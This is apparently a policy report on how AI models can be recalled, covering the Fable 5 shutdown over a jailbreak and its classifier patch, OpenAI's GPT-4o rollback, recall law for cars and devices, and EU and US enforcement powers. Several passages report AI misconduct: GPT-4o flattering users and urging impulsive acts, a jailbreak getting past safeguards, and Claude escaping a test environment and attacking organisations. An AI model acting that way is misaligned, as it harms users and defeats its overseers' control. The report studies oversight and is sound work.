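Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but two days later the talks had stalled. Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that officials demanded safeguards nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible for any current model. The US official who spoke to Axios said that Anthropic wanted to prove it had already resolved the problem, but that CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate. Anthropic then made further fixes, and agency heads gradually approved them.

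On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, which Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it came back first because its users were a short list of organisations that the government could approve. Fable 5 was for the general public, so its return depended on the safeguards.

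Anthropic fixed the problem by training a new safety classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reports that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest Fable 5 may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure applies only to this technique, not to jailbreaks that nobody has found yet.

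The new classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, so the patch inconveniences ordinary programmers. According to AWS documentation, Amazon Bedrock answers a blocked request with a technically successful response labeled as a refusal. A customer's software has to check for that label, or it may treat the refusal as an ordinary answer.

The classifier works outside the model, so the patch blocked one way to reach the model's hacking skills but did not remove them. Anthropic had little reason to remove them, because Mythos 5's users wanted those skills for defence.

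According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". This is hard to reconcile with the US official's account that CAISI rejected the first changes. Perhaps CAISI considered the safeguards strong by industry standards but not strong enough for a model with Mythos's abilities.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirms that it was working on Bedrock the same day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that it was still unclear how Anthropic had addressed the Commerce Department's concerns, particularly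 about access by foreign nationals. It is also unclear how much of the delay was due to engineering and how much to negotiation.

The episode is ambiguous evidence of a developer's willingness to recall its own model. Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, then complied within hours of receiving a legal order. A company would have done this whether it sincerely believed the alarm was false or was protecting a new product shortly before selling shares to the public. Anthropic had cut off the telecommunications company without an order, but that meant losing only one customer. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had paused access or moved to fix the flaw. If so, a short voluntary pause would probably have harmed Anthropic less than the 19 days it lost.

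### OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o, then brings it back

In April 2025, without any government order, OpenAI recalled an update that had made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised that this behaviour could pose a risk to mental health.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward agreement. Combined with other changes, this seems to have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update after the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests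 that OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy.

OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. This reduced much of the harm without changing the model's weights. On Monday OpenAI began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) includes posts by chief executive Sam Altman showing that free users got the old version back before paying users. ChatGPT had 500 million active users at the time.

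OpenAI thus contained the problem within hours and removed its source within about two days of recognising it. It also had good reason to do so, because the previous version was only days out of date and few customers could have come to depend on an update that had been out for a weekend. Many users were already complaining. The rollback is good evidence that a developer will undo a mistake when doing so is popular and causes little disruption.

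Three months later OpenAI removed GPT-4o altogether, for commercial reasons. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it withdrew the older models from ordinary ChatGPT accounts without notice (Willison 2025). Users protested. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, some had lost workflows they had carefully built, while others missed a conversational style that felt supportive or even complimentary. Several said they had cancelled their subscriptions. On 8 August Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users had it by default.

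This shows how quickly a developer can give way when customers are attached to a model, although OpenAI wasn't withdrawing the model for safety reasons and might have held out longer if it had been. Some users valued a milder form of the trait that OpenAI had treated as a fault in April. A developer that withdraws a model for being too flattering, or for encouraging dependence, should expect the most affected users to object the loudest.

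OpenAI prepared better the next time. In January 2026 it gave two weeks' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. By then it had added controls that let users make newer models warmer, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, according to OpenAI (2026). Based on the 500 million users of April 2025, that would be half a million people. Some users began building their own versions, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

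### Copies that a shutdown can miss

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that programmers could also still build products on GPT-4o through the company's programming interface after it left ChatGPT. OpenAI kept that access open deliberately, but a developer recalling a model could remove it from its best-known product and accidentally leave it available through others.

To recall a model, a developer may also need the cooperation of its cloud partners. In June 2026 AWS acted on Anthropic's request the same evening. O'Brien and colleagues recommend requiring every partner that holds the weights to carry out the developer's decisions. They also advise developers to keep records of which partners run copies themselves and which only pass requests on. According to AWS (2026), Anthropic now designates some of its models, including Fable 5.1, as Covered Models, whose rules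 on data retention, safety review and access apply wherever the models are offered. Common rules should make a recall across several clouds easier, but they don't enable Anthropic to shut off a model on each cloud itself.

Some hosts let customers fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples. Each customer then has a separate version, which may keep running after the host withdraws or repairs the original. O'Brien and colleagues list retracting fine-tuned versions as a separate measure. The host can find these versions while they stay on its servers, but it has to know which ones came from the hazardous model. It may also have to test each one, since further training can weaken a model's safeguards.

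The developer's own staff may keep using the model too. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but not its American ones. Anthropic announced that it was removing access for all users, but did not say whether that included its American staff. If the hazard is a jailbreak, trusted staff may be able to keep using the model without harm, and engineers need it to make the repair. If the model itself misbehaves, internal use could be the most dangerous kind, because staff may give it more access and fewer safeguards than customers do. In the scenario where the night team shuts down a model, the company also cancels its plans to fine-tune that model and keeps earlier models offline until it has checked them for the same behaviour.

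A developer cannot withdraw, patch or restrict a stolen copy of its model's weights. Cloud companies may be able to help, because running a large model for many users takes a lot of computing power, which most people rent. O'Brien and colleagues propose that these companies check the identity of their biggest customers, help trace a harmful model to whoever is running it and shut it off. A thief with suitable hardware could avoid using a cloud company. Because Fable 5's classifiers are separate from its weights, someone who stole only the weights would in effect have Mythos 5, and neither the June shutdown nor the new classifier would affect that copy.

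## What product recall law requires

A company that sells heaters or cars loses control of each one once it is sold, much as a developer loses control of weights that someone else has copied. Product recall law deals with this by requiring the maker to report a defect, warn the people who have the product and pay for a remedy, and by giving a regulator some means of checking the result.

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees recalls of most household goods, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle recalls, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical device recalls. In the EU, the General Product Safety Regulation has applied since December 2024 to consumer goods that no more specific safety law covers. US regulators also call it a recall when the maker repairs a product where it is or updates its software.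 Under the EU regulation, a recall means only getting a product back from consumers, and other fixes are treated as corrective measures.

### From the first report to closure

| Step | US consumer goods | US vehicles | US medical devices | EU consumer goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report to the regulator | Within 24 hours | Within 5 working days | Within 10 working days | Immediately, through an online portal |
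| Who can order a recall | The CPSC, after a formal hearing | NHTSA, after hearing the manufacturer's case | The FDA, after first ordering the company to stop distribution and warn users | National authorities |
| Notice | Direct contact where possible, plus press releases, websites and shop posters | A letter to each registered owner, normally within 60 days of the report | Letters to the distributors, hospitals and others who received the device | Direct contact with every customer the company can identify, and a public notice if it can't reach them all |
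| Remedy | Free repair, replacement or refund | Free repair, replacement or refund, for up to 15 years after the first sale | Correction or removal. The FDA can also order repair, replacement or refund | Usually a free choice between at least two of repair, replacement and refund |
| Checks | Monthly progress reports | Quarterly progress reports | The company contacts a share of recipients, up to all of them for the worst hazards | Vary by country |
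| Closure | CPSC staff close the case once they consider the plan complete | None | The FDA ends the recall when it is reasonable to assume the company has removed or corrected the devices | Varies by country |

The deadlines start at different moments. For consumer goods, the 24 hours start when a company has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product is dangerously defective, according to the CPSC. CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions* explains that a company that is truly uncertain may first take a reasonable time to investigate, but CPSC staff advise, "when in doubt, report." A carmaker's five days start when it decides that a safety defect exists, so a slow internal process can delay the report, although NHTSA can penalise a company that should have decided sooner. A device maker reports a recall only after starting it, but must separately report deaths and serious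 injuries, generally within 30 days.

Most recalls are voluntary, meaning the company acts before a regulator orders it to. Orders are slow because companies can contest them, and the CPSC's Fast Track programme rewards companies for not waiting for one. If a company reports a possible defect and starts a consumer recall within 20 working days, CPSC staff may skip the preliminary finding that the product is hazardous, according to a guide from the trade association PPAI. The company avoids an official finding against it, and customers get the remedy sooner. The word "voluntary" can mislead customers about the danger, and the EU Regulation bans both it and "precautionary" from recall notices.

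Regulators often measure whether companies carried out a recall, but less often whether it made people safer. CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness* page lists reducing the hazard among the results a recall should produce. Yet the agency judged its recalls by the correction rate alone, the share of recalled units that the company has refunded, replaced or repaired. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, warned that this measure might not be accurate enough. It also found that only 61% of companies had submitted more than three quarters of their monthly progress reports.

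### How many units a recall reaches

Many recalled products stay in use. CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (2018) gives an overall correction rate of 65% for 865 closed cases from fiscal years 2014 to 2016. That includes units still with manufacturers, distributors and shops, which are easy to find, so the rate for products already in homes was presumably lower. In 32 recalls that the CPSC studied for a report to Congress, about 25% of the consumers thought to be using the product contacted the company. The advocacy group Kids In Danger reviewed children's products recalled in 2022 and counted only 22% as returned, repaired or destroyed, WHIO-TV reported.

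Carmakers have a great advantage in recalls because every vehicle has an identification number and the states register its owner. Even so, by the time NHTSA reported in 2021 on the passenger vehicles recalled in 2018, owners had brought in only 69% of them for repair, according to the GAO. The rate can keep rising for years because vehicle recalls do not expire (NHTSA, 2025). But an analysis by the company Recall Masters, summarised in Digital Dealer's *Recalls Were Up in 2025, but So Were Completed Repairs* (2026), found that long-term completion stalls between 75% and 87%.

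The shortfall arises partly because the maker often doesn't know who has the product. Shops rarely record who bought a toaster, and even when they do, the buyer may resell it. US dealers can sell a used car with an unrepaired defect, and the recall notice may go to the previous owner. Spare parts can also run short.

Other owners get the notice and ignore it. In CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts* (2018), the opening speaker says that many people don't bother with a free remedy for a cheap product and may throw it away instead. Some judge the risk to be small and keep using the product, perhaps more carefully. According to the GAO, NHTSA produced a plan in 2025 for regular research into what influences repairs, and its officials said in January 2026 that some of the first steps were almost complete.

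The correction rate therefore understates success when someone throws away a faulty heater, which can no longer hurt anyone but doesn't count as corrected. It also overstates success when the remedy doesn't work. This second error matters more in software recalls, because an update can reach almost every unit whether or not it fixes the fault.

### Tesla's Autopilot update

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 US vehicles with Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but needs the driver's constant supervision. NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to play a part. Tesla described the defect as Autopilot controls that "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" (quoted in NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024).

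Tesla fixed this with a software update that made warnings larger on some models, increased monitoring of drivers just after they switched Autopilot on, and suspended the system for a week if a driver repeatedly failed to pay attention. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) lists 1,821,966 vehicles (90%) as remedied by the first quarterly report and 2,002,587 (98.6%) by mid-2025. Few recalls that require a garage visit come close to that rate.

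NHTSA nevertheless opened an inquiry in April 2024 into whether the remedy worked. By then it knew of 20 crashes in vehicles that already had the update, according to its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). In nine, the car hit something in its path. In six, the car lost grip, and in the other five the driver had accidentally cancelled the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on. When NHTSA's testers obscured the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference in when the warnings began under the old and new software.

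Tesla had addressed accidental cancellation with an optional setting that turns off automated steering and cruise control together. The setting was off by default in existing cars, so drivers had to find it in a menu to turn it on. They could also turn it off again, even while driving. A car could therefore count as remedied with this part of the remedy turned off.

The update may have prevented other crashes, so twenty crashes don't prove that it failed. To judge whether it worked, NHTSA needed crash rates, and its letter asked Tesla for the weekly miles driven on Autopilot with and without the update. A remote fix can satisfy NHTSA, which in June 2026 closed an investigation of Tesla's power steering begun in 2023, citing a recall in which Tesla fixed the problem remotely (Quartz (2026)). But the steering fault had an electrical cause that engineers could measure, whereas the Autopilot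 update's success depended on how drivers responded to it.

### Waymo's repeated recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, owns all the vehicles that its recalls have covered, so it doesn't need to trace other owners or persuade them to install an update. If delivering a fix were enough, its recalls should be among the most successful anywhere.

In August 2025 a software release changed how Waymo's cars predicted what other road users would do. The software then treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, before it filed the recall in December, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

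A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school bus incidents had occurred after the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026)). Later changes may have solved the problem, but citations are an incomplete record. The first known incident in Waymo's filing did not lead to a citation, and the company found it through its own monitoring.

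Waymo has had similar trouble on freeways. After several of its cars drove into construction zones in April and May 2026, it restricted freeway driving and developed a fix. All 3,871 affected vehicles had the new software by 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo's taxis had eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide.

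On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, which together seem to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo is still working on the remedy. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had completed the update for this second recall on 6 November, nearly two weeks before filing, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

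Waymo had delivered its June update to every affected car, but its cars were entering closed lanes again within about three months. These autumn incidents may have had a different cause from those in spring. Keeping the cars off freeways is a cruder measure, but it works while it is in force. Waymo had taken a similar step in April 2026, when it tightened its weather limits because of flooded roads while it developed a remedy (NHTSA (2026)).

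### What carries over to a hosted model

A hosted model resembles Waymo's fleet. The developer and its cloud partners run all the authorised copies, so they can patch every one and restrict use while they work on a repair. The correction rate would be close to 100% almost at once, and a regulator would learn very little from it. The regulator would learn more by counting incidents after the patch and having outsiders test the patched model, including with attacks the developer hadn't prepared for.

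The duty to report early would also suit AI models. A rule like the CPSC's could cover serious jailbreaks that have not yet harmed anyone, which current AI incident laws mostly don't. It would need a severity threshold, or developers would constantly be reporting minor ones. Fast Track would also be worth copying. In June 2026, US officials went from phone calls to an export-control order within a day, and an established procedure for quick voluntary recalls might have given both sides a better option.

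The Tesla recall is a useful precedent for treating weak safeguards as a defect, even when the harm also requires someone to misuse the product. The comparison is limited because someone using a jailbreak, unlike an inattentive driver, is trying to defeat the safeguards and will look for another way past the classifier after a patch.

A developer can easily notify users who have accounts with it, but it is harder to reach people who use the model through another company's product. Vehicle law offers a partial solution, in which the maker of a defective part uses NHTSA's recall form to list the manufacturers that bought the part. A model developer could similarly tell the regulator which companies build on its model, and those companies could warn their own customers. For models on Amazon Bedrock, AWS would probably have to supply the list.

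The remedy fits AI models less well. A faulty heater mainly endangers its owner's household, so the owner has a reason to accept a repair. A jailbroken model often harms strangers, and its user may see a patch only as a loss of useful features. Whoever hosts the model can impose the patch anyway. When the weights have been downloaded, nobody has a register of the copies, and other people may have altered them. There is then no reliable way to notify everyone who has a copy or to calculate a correction rate.

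### Whether a model is a product

Most of these duties would apply to a model only if the law treated it, or something containing it, as a product. US vehicle law already covers software in cars, and Waymo's school bus filing lists the driving software itself as the recalled equipment. The FDA regulates some software with a medical purpose as a device. A general-purpose chatbot usually falls under neither regime. The Consumer Product Safety Act covers "articles" for consumers' use, but whether a model that people use over a network is an article is unsettled. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation doesn't mention software in its definition of a product, though it requires companies to consider a product's learning and predictive functions when they assess its safety. The EU AI Act creates separate powers over models.

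Courts also have to decide what counts as a product when someone sues for compensation. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that the chatbot app Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. This was an early ruling by one trial court, and defects are hard to separate from ideas when a model's dangerous output consists of words.

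The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive is clearer. It lists software as a product, whether installed or used over a network, and its preamble treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A model built into such a system would probably count as a component, whose maker can also be liable. The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under a 1985 directive that doesn't mention software.

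The Directive deals with compensation and gives no one the power to order a recall. But it makes ignoring a hazard more expensive, because a manufacturer that can update its software may be liable for harm that a missing safety update would have prevented. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), or damage to their property or private data. A company whose servers were hacked using a jailbroken model would need another legal basis for its claim.

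## Who can force a private developer to recall a model

The European Commission has an explicit legal power to seek the recall of a general-purpose AI model, though it had apparently never used it by early December 2026. The US government has no statute for this purpose, but in June it used an export-control letter to force Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Lawyers dispute the letter's legality. Other authorities can act against a developer under privacy, consumer protection or internet law, but most of these powers are slow to use or apply only within one jurisdiction.

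| Lever | Who holds it | Can it reach a model already in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Recall request under the EU AI Act | European Commission | Yes, within the EU |
| Data protection order | National authorities in the EU | Yes, within one country, if the developer has mishandled personal data |
| Export-control letter | US Commerce Department | It did in June 2026, worldwide, for hosted models |
| Order to delete a model | US Federal Trade Commission, mostly through settlements | Yes, but it may come years late |
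| State lawsuit | State attorneys general | Only if a court grants an order |
| White House accord | Nobody, since it is voluntary | No |
| Suspension of a service | Chinese regulators | Yes, for services to the public in mainland China |

### The European procedure

The European Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). It has had formal powers to do so since 2 August 2026, but it describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first choice and reserves the formal powers for cases that dialogue doesn't resolve.

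The formal procedure starts with a request for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a misleading answer.

If the answers don't show whether the developer is complying, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record their tests. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed that rule, because a developer that could watch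 the tests might adapt the model's behaviour to them.

Before any of these steps, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk then offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can end an investigation by promising to change their conduct. A developer could therefore avoid a recall by agreeing to a patch.

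The last step is Article 93, under which the Commission may request that the developer comply with its obligations, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In the Commission's published text, only a request to reduce a systemic risk depends on an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern". On a literal reading, a recall request need only be "necessary and appropriate", so the Commission could make one without evaluating the model first. The EU's Court of Justice might overturn such a request, since Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that the court can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act.

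A developer that ignores the European Commission's request to recall a model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101*. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. Article 93 doesn't let the Commission switch off a model itself, so a developer willing to risk the fine could keep a hazardous model running for weeks, and probably for months.

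The July regulation, which took effect on 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, adds a faster route. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the developer appears on first examination to have broken the Act. This route would not help if a developer had followed all the rules and a hazard still appeared.

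A developer might also dispute whether the Commission could give itself this power. The regulation relies on two articles of the Act that authorise detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine, and neither mentions interim measures.

The procedure applies to models already in use, but it has gaps. Developers of models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes, so the Commission has less to enforce against those models until then. The Act also covers only the EU market, so a developer could comply with a recall request by closing access in the EU and leaving the model running elsewhere.

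### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the requests to 1 September and says they went to more than 30 companies.

On 11 September, when a journalist asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models." Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly linked a recall to specific incidents before.

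In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In November it asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

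These cases are an awkward first test of the Act because it exempts research, and both incidents happened during the companies' own tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. Even if they do, a recall would be an odd remedy for incidents that happened before the public was involved.

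The Commission may also lack the staff for a harder case. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 by 2030. In November, Pour Demain, other groups, two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use every available measure, up to fines and removal from the market.

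National data protection authorities in the EU have moved faster. At the end of March 2023 the Italian authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. Users in other countries were unaffected. The authority could act because the case concerned personal data, and it could not have used the same power against a model that was dangerous only because it was good at hacking.

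### The letter of June 2026

An is-informed letter is a private notice from the US Commerce Department that immediately requires one company to have an export licence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send one without the public consultation required for a new regulation. BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* treats the tool as familiar but the breadth of the June letter as unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national anywhere in the world.

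Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the letter cited two provisions. The first, section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela. That is a strange basis for excluding Canadians and Germans, and the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

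The second provision, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A frontier model fits that description much better. But both provisions concern exports, so Commerce still had to show that letting someone use a model counts as an export.

### Does using a model export it?

Export controls mainly cover things that can cross a border, such as model weights. Whoever receives the weights file has the whole technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights "the cleanest fit" for these powers. Under the deemed-export rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

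The weights of a hosted model never leave the host's servers, however, so controlling them would not affect ordinary users. It would mainly affect employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. Rozenshtein warns that this might lock out some of the researchers needed to repair the model.

To reach users, Commerce has to argue that answering a prompt "releases" the technology behind the answer. The Harvard Law Review essay considers this a stretch. BIS explained in 2016 that neither a brief look at an item nor theoretical access to it is necessarily a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these regulations. A Fable 5 user sees only the model's answers, not its weights, architecture or source code.

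Commerce could reply that users can copy the technology through distillation, and Anthropic itself has complained of foreign laboratories doing this. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but excludes object code, which computers run, even though engineers can, with a lot of effort, work backwards from object code to source code. The essay argues that there is no good reason to be stricter about the laborious copying of a model.

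Commerce could also argue that some of the models' answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably includes answers that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. This argument avoids the problem of release because the user receives the answer. But it would support blocking dangerous answers, and would support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block them. The letter also imposed its licence requirement on the two models, without mentioning individual answers.

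Other legal routes look no easier. The Biden administration put the weights of some advanced models on the export control list, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia under its sanctions powers, which cover more than exports. But the law behind those sanctions bars controls on "informational materials", which could include a model's answers.

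On balance the critics have the better argument, at least about ordinary users. Commerce has a strong legal case for controlling the weights, but a much weaker one for restricting someone who types a question from Toronto. Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible on its face, but he wrote the day before the letter became public and had to guess at what it cited. The Harvard Law Review essay, written with access to the text, calls the legal support "novel and uncertain".

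No court had settled the matter when the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, had sued a week earlier, but the end of the controls may have left the court with little to decide. Anthropic chose to negotiate, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. That choice is understandable because a lawsuit could have taken longer than the 19 days Fable 5 was offline. But it also made a legally doubtful order as effective as a sound one would have been.

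### How Commerce defended the letter

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the letter before a House committee in July. He testified that no other departments had reviewed it and that none had to. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but BIS can send an is-informed letter without their formal approval. When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about the reported warning from Amazon's chief executive, Kessler answered, "It wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). He said the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, is responsible for this work.

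Jayapal objected to improvised enforcement. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing transparent rules for everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should look harder at the agency's policies before funding more enforcement. Kessler expected more rules on frontier models but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

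Skipping these reviews helped make the letter fast enough to be useful. A second department might have asked why a provision about military intelligence applied to the whole world, but its review might have taken a week.

Kessler made clear that the letter could serve as a warning to other developers. A June executive order had invited developers to share frontier models with the government up to 30 days before release, but expressly created no licensing requirement. Asked what would make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". HSF Kramer questions how voluntary such a review can be, and cites reports that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

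The same letter might not work as a recall next time. It shut off the models worldwide only because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans. While the controls were in force, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality. A developer that could check nationality reliably could obey such a letter by locking out foreigners and leaving the dangerous model running for everyone in the United States who passed the check.

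Export law also has an exception for widely disseminated software. Anthropic could have tried to use it for Fable 5, and the argument would be much stronger for an open-weight model that anyone can download. A developer based in China could ignore the letter.

### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has made companies destroy models, which goes further than withdrawing them. A 2021 settlement required the photo storage company Everalbum to delete the facial recognition models and algorithms it had built with customers' pictures. A 2022 settlement similarly required the weight-loss company WW to delete models and algorithms built with data collected from children. In both cases, the FTC reasoned that a company should not keep what it gained from data it had no right to use.

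The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid comes closer to a safety recall. Rite Aid's facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Under a settlement announced in December 2023, the company could not use such technology for surveillance for five years. It also had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same. That last duty addresses a problem for any model recall in which others besides the owner hold copies.

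But Rite Aid had stopped using the system in 2020, more than three years before the settlement. The FTC can ask a court for a faster injunction, though it would have to show that the developer was probably acting unfairly or deceptively. It might be able to show this if the company had lied about its safeguards. The case would be harder to make if the company had been honest about a jailbreak it could not fully prevent, and the agency's usual reason for deletion, misuse of data, would not apply. None of these settlements involved a large general-purpose model with millions of users.

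### State law and the case against OpenAI

California's SB 53, which requires developers to report safety incidents, lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation but does not give anyone the power to order a recall. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down every copy under their control of a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

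A state can still go to court under its general laws. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Judges can order a defendant to change its conduct as well as pay, so such a suit could in principle lead to a restriction on a model. Withdrawal seems unlikely here because the models were in internal tests with reduced safeguards, and a court that agreed with California could more sensibly order OpenAI to change how it tests models.

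Such a case will also probably take years, and OpenAI may have retired the models for its own reasons by then. The prospect of damages may do more to encourage an early recall than any eventual court order.

### The White House accord

In September 2026 several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor might find a hazard sooner or press a company to act on one. But the accord gives no one the power to force a company to withdraw a model already in use, and a company that disagreed with its auditor could keep the model running without breaking any law.

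### Suspending a service in China

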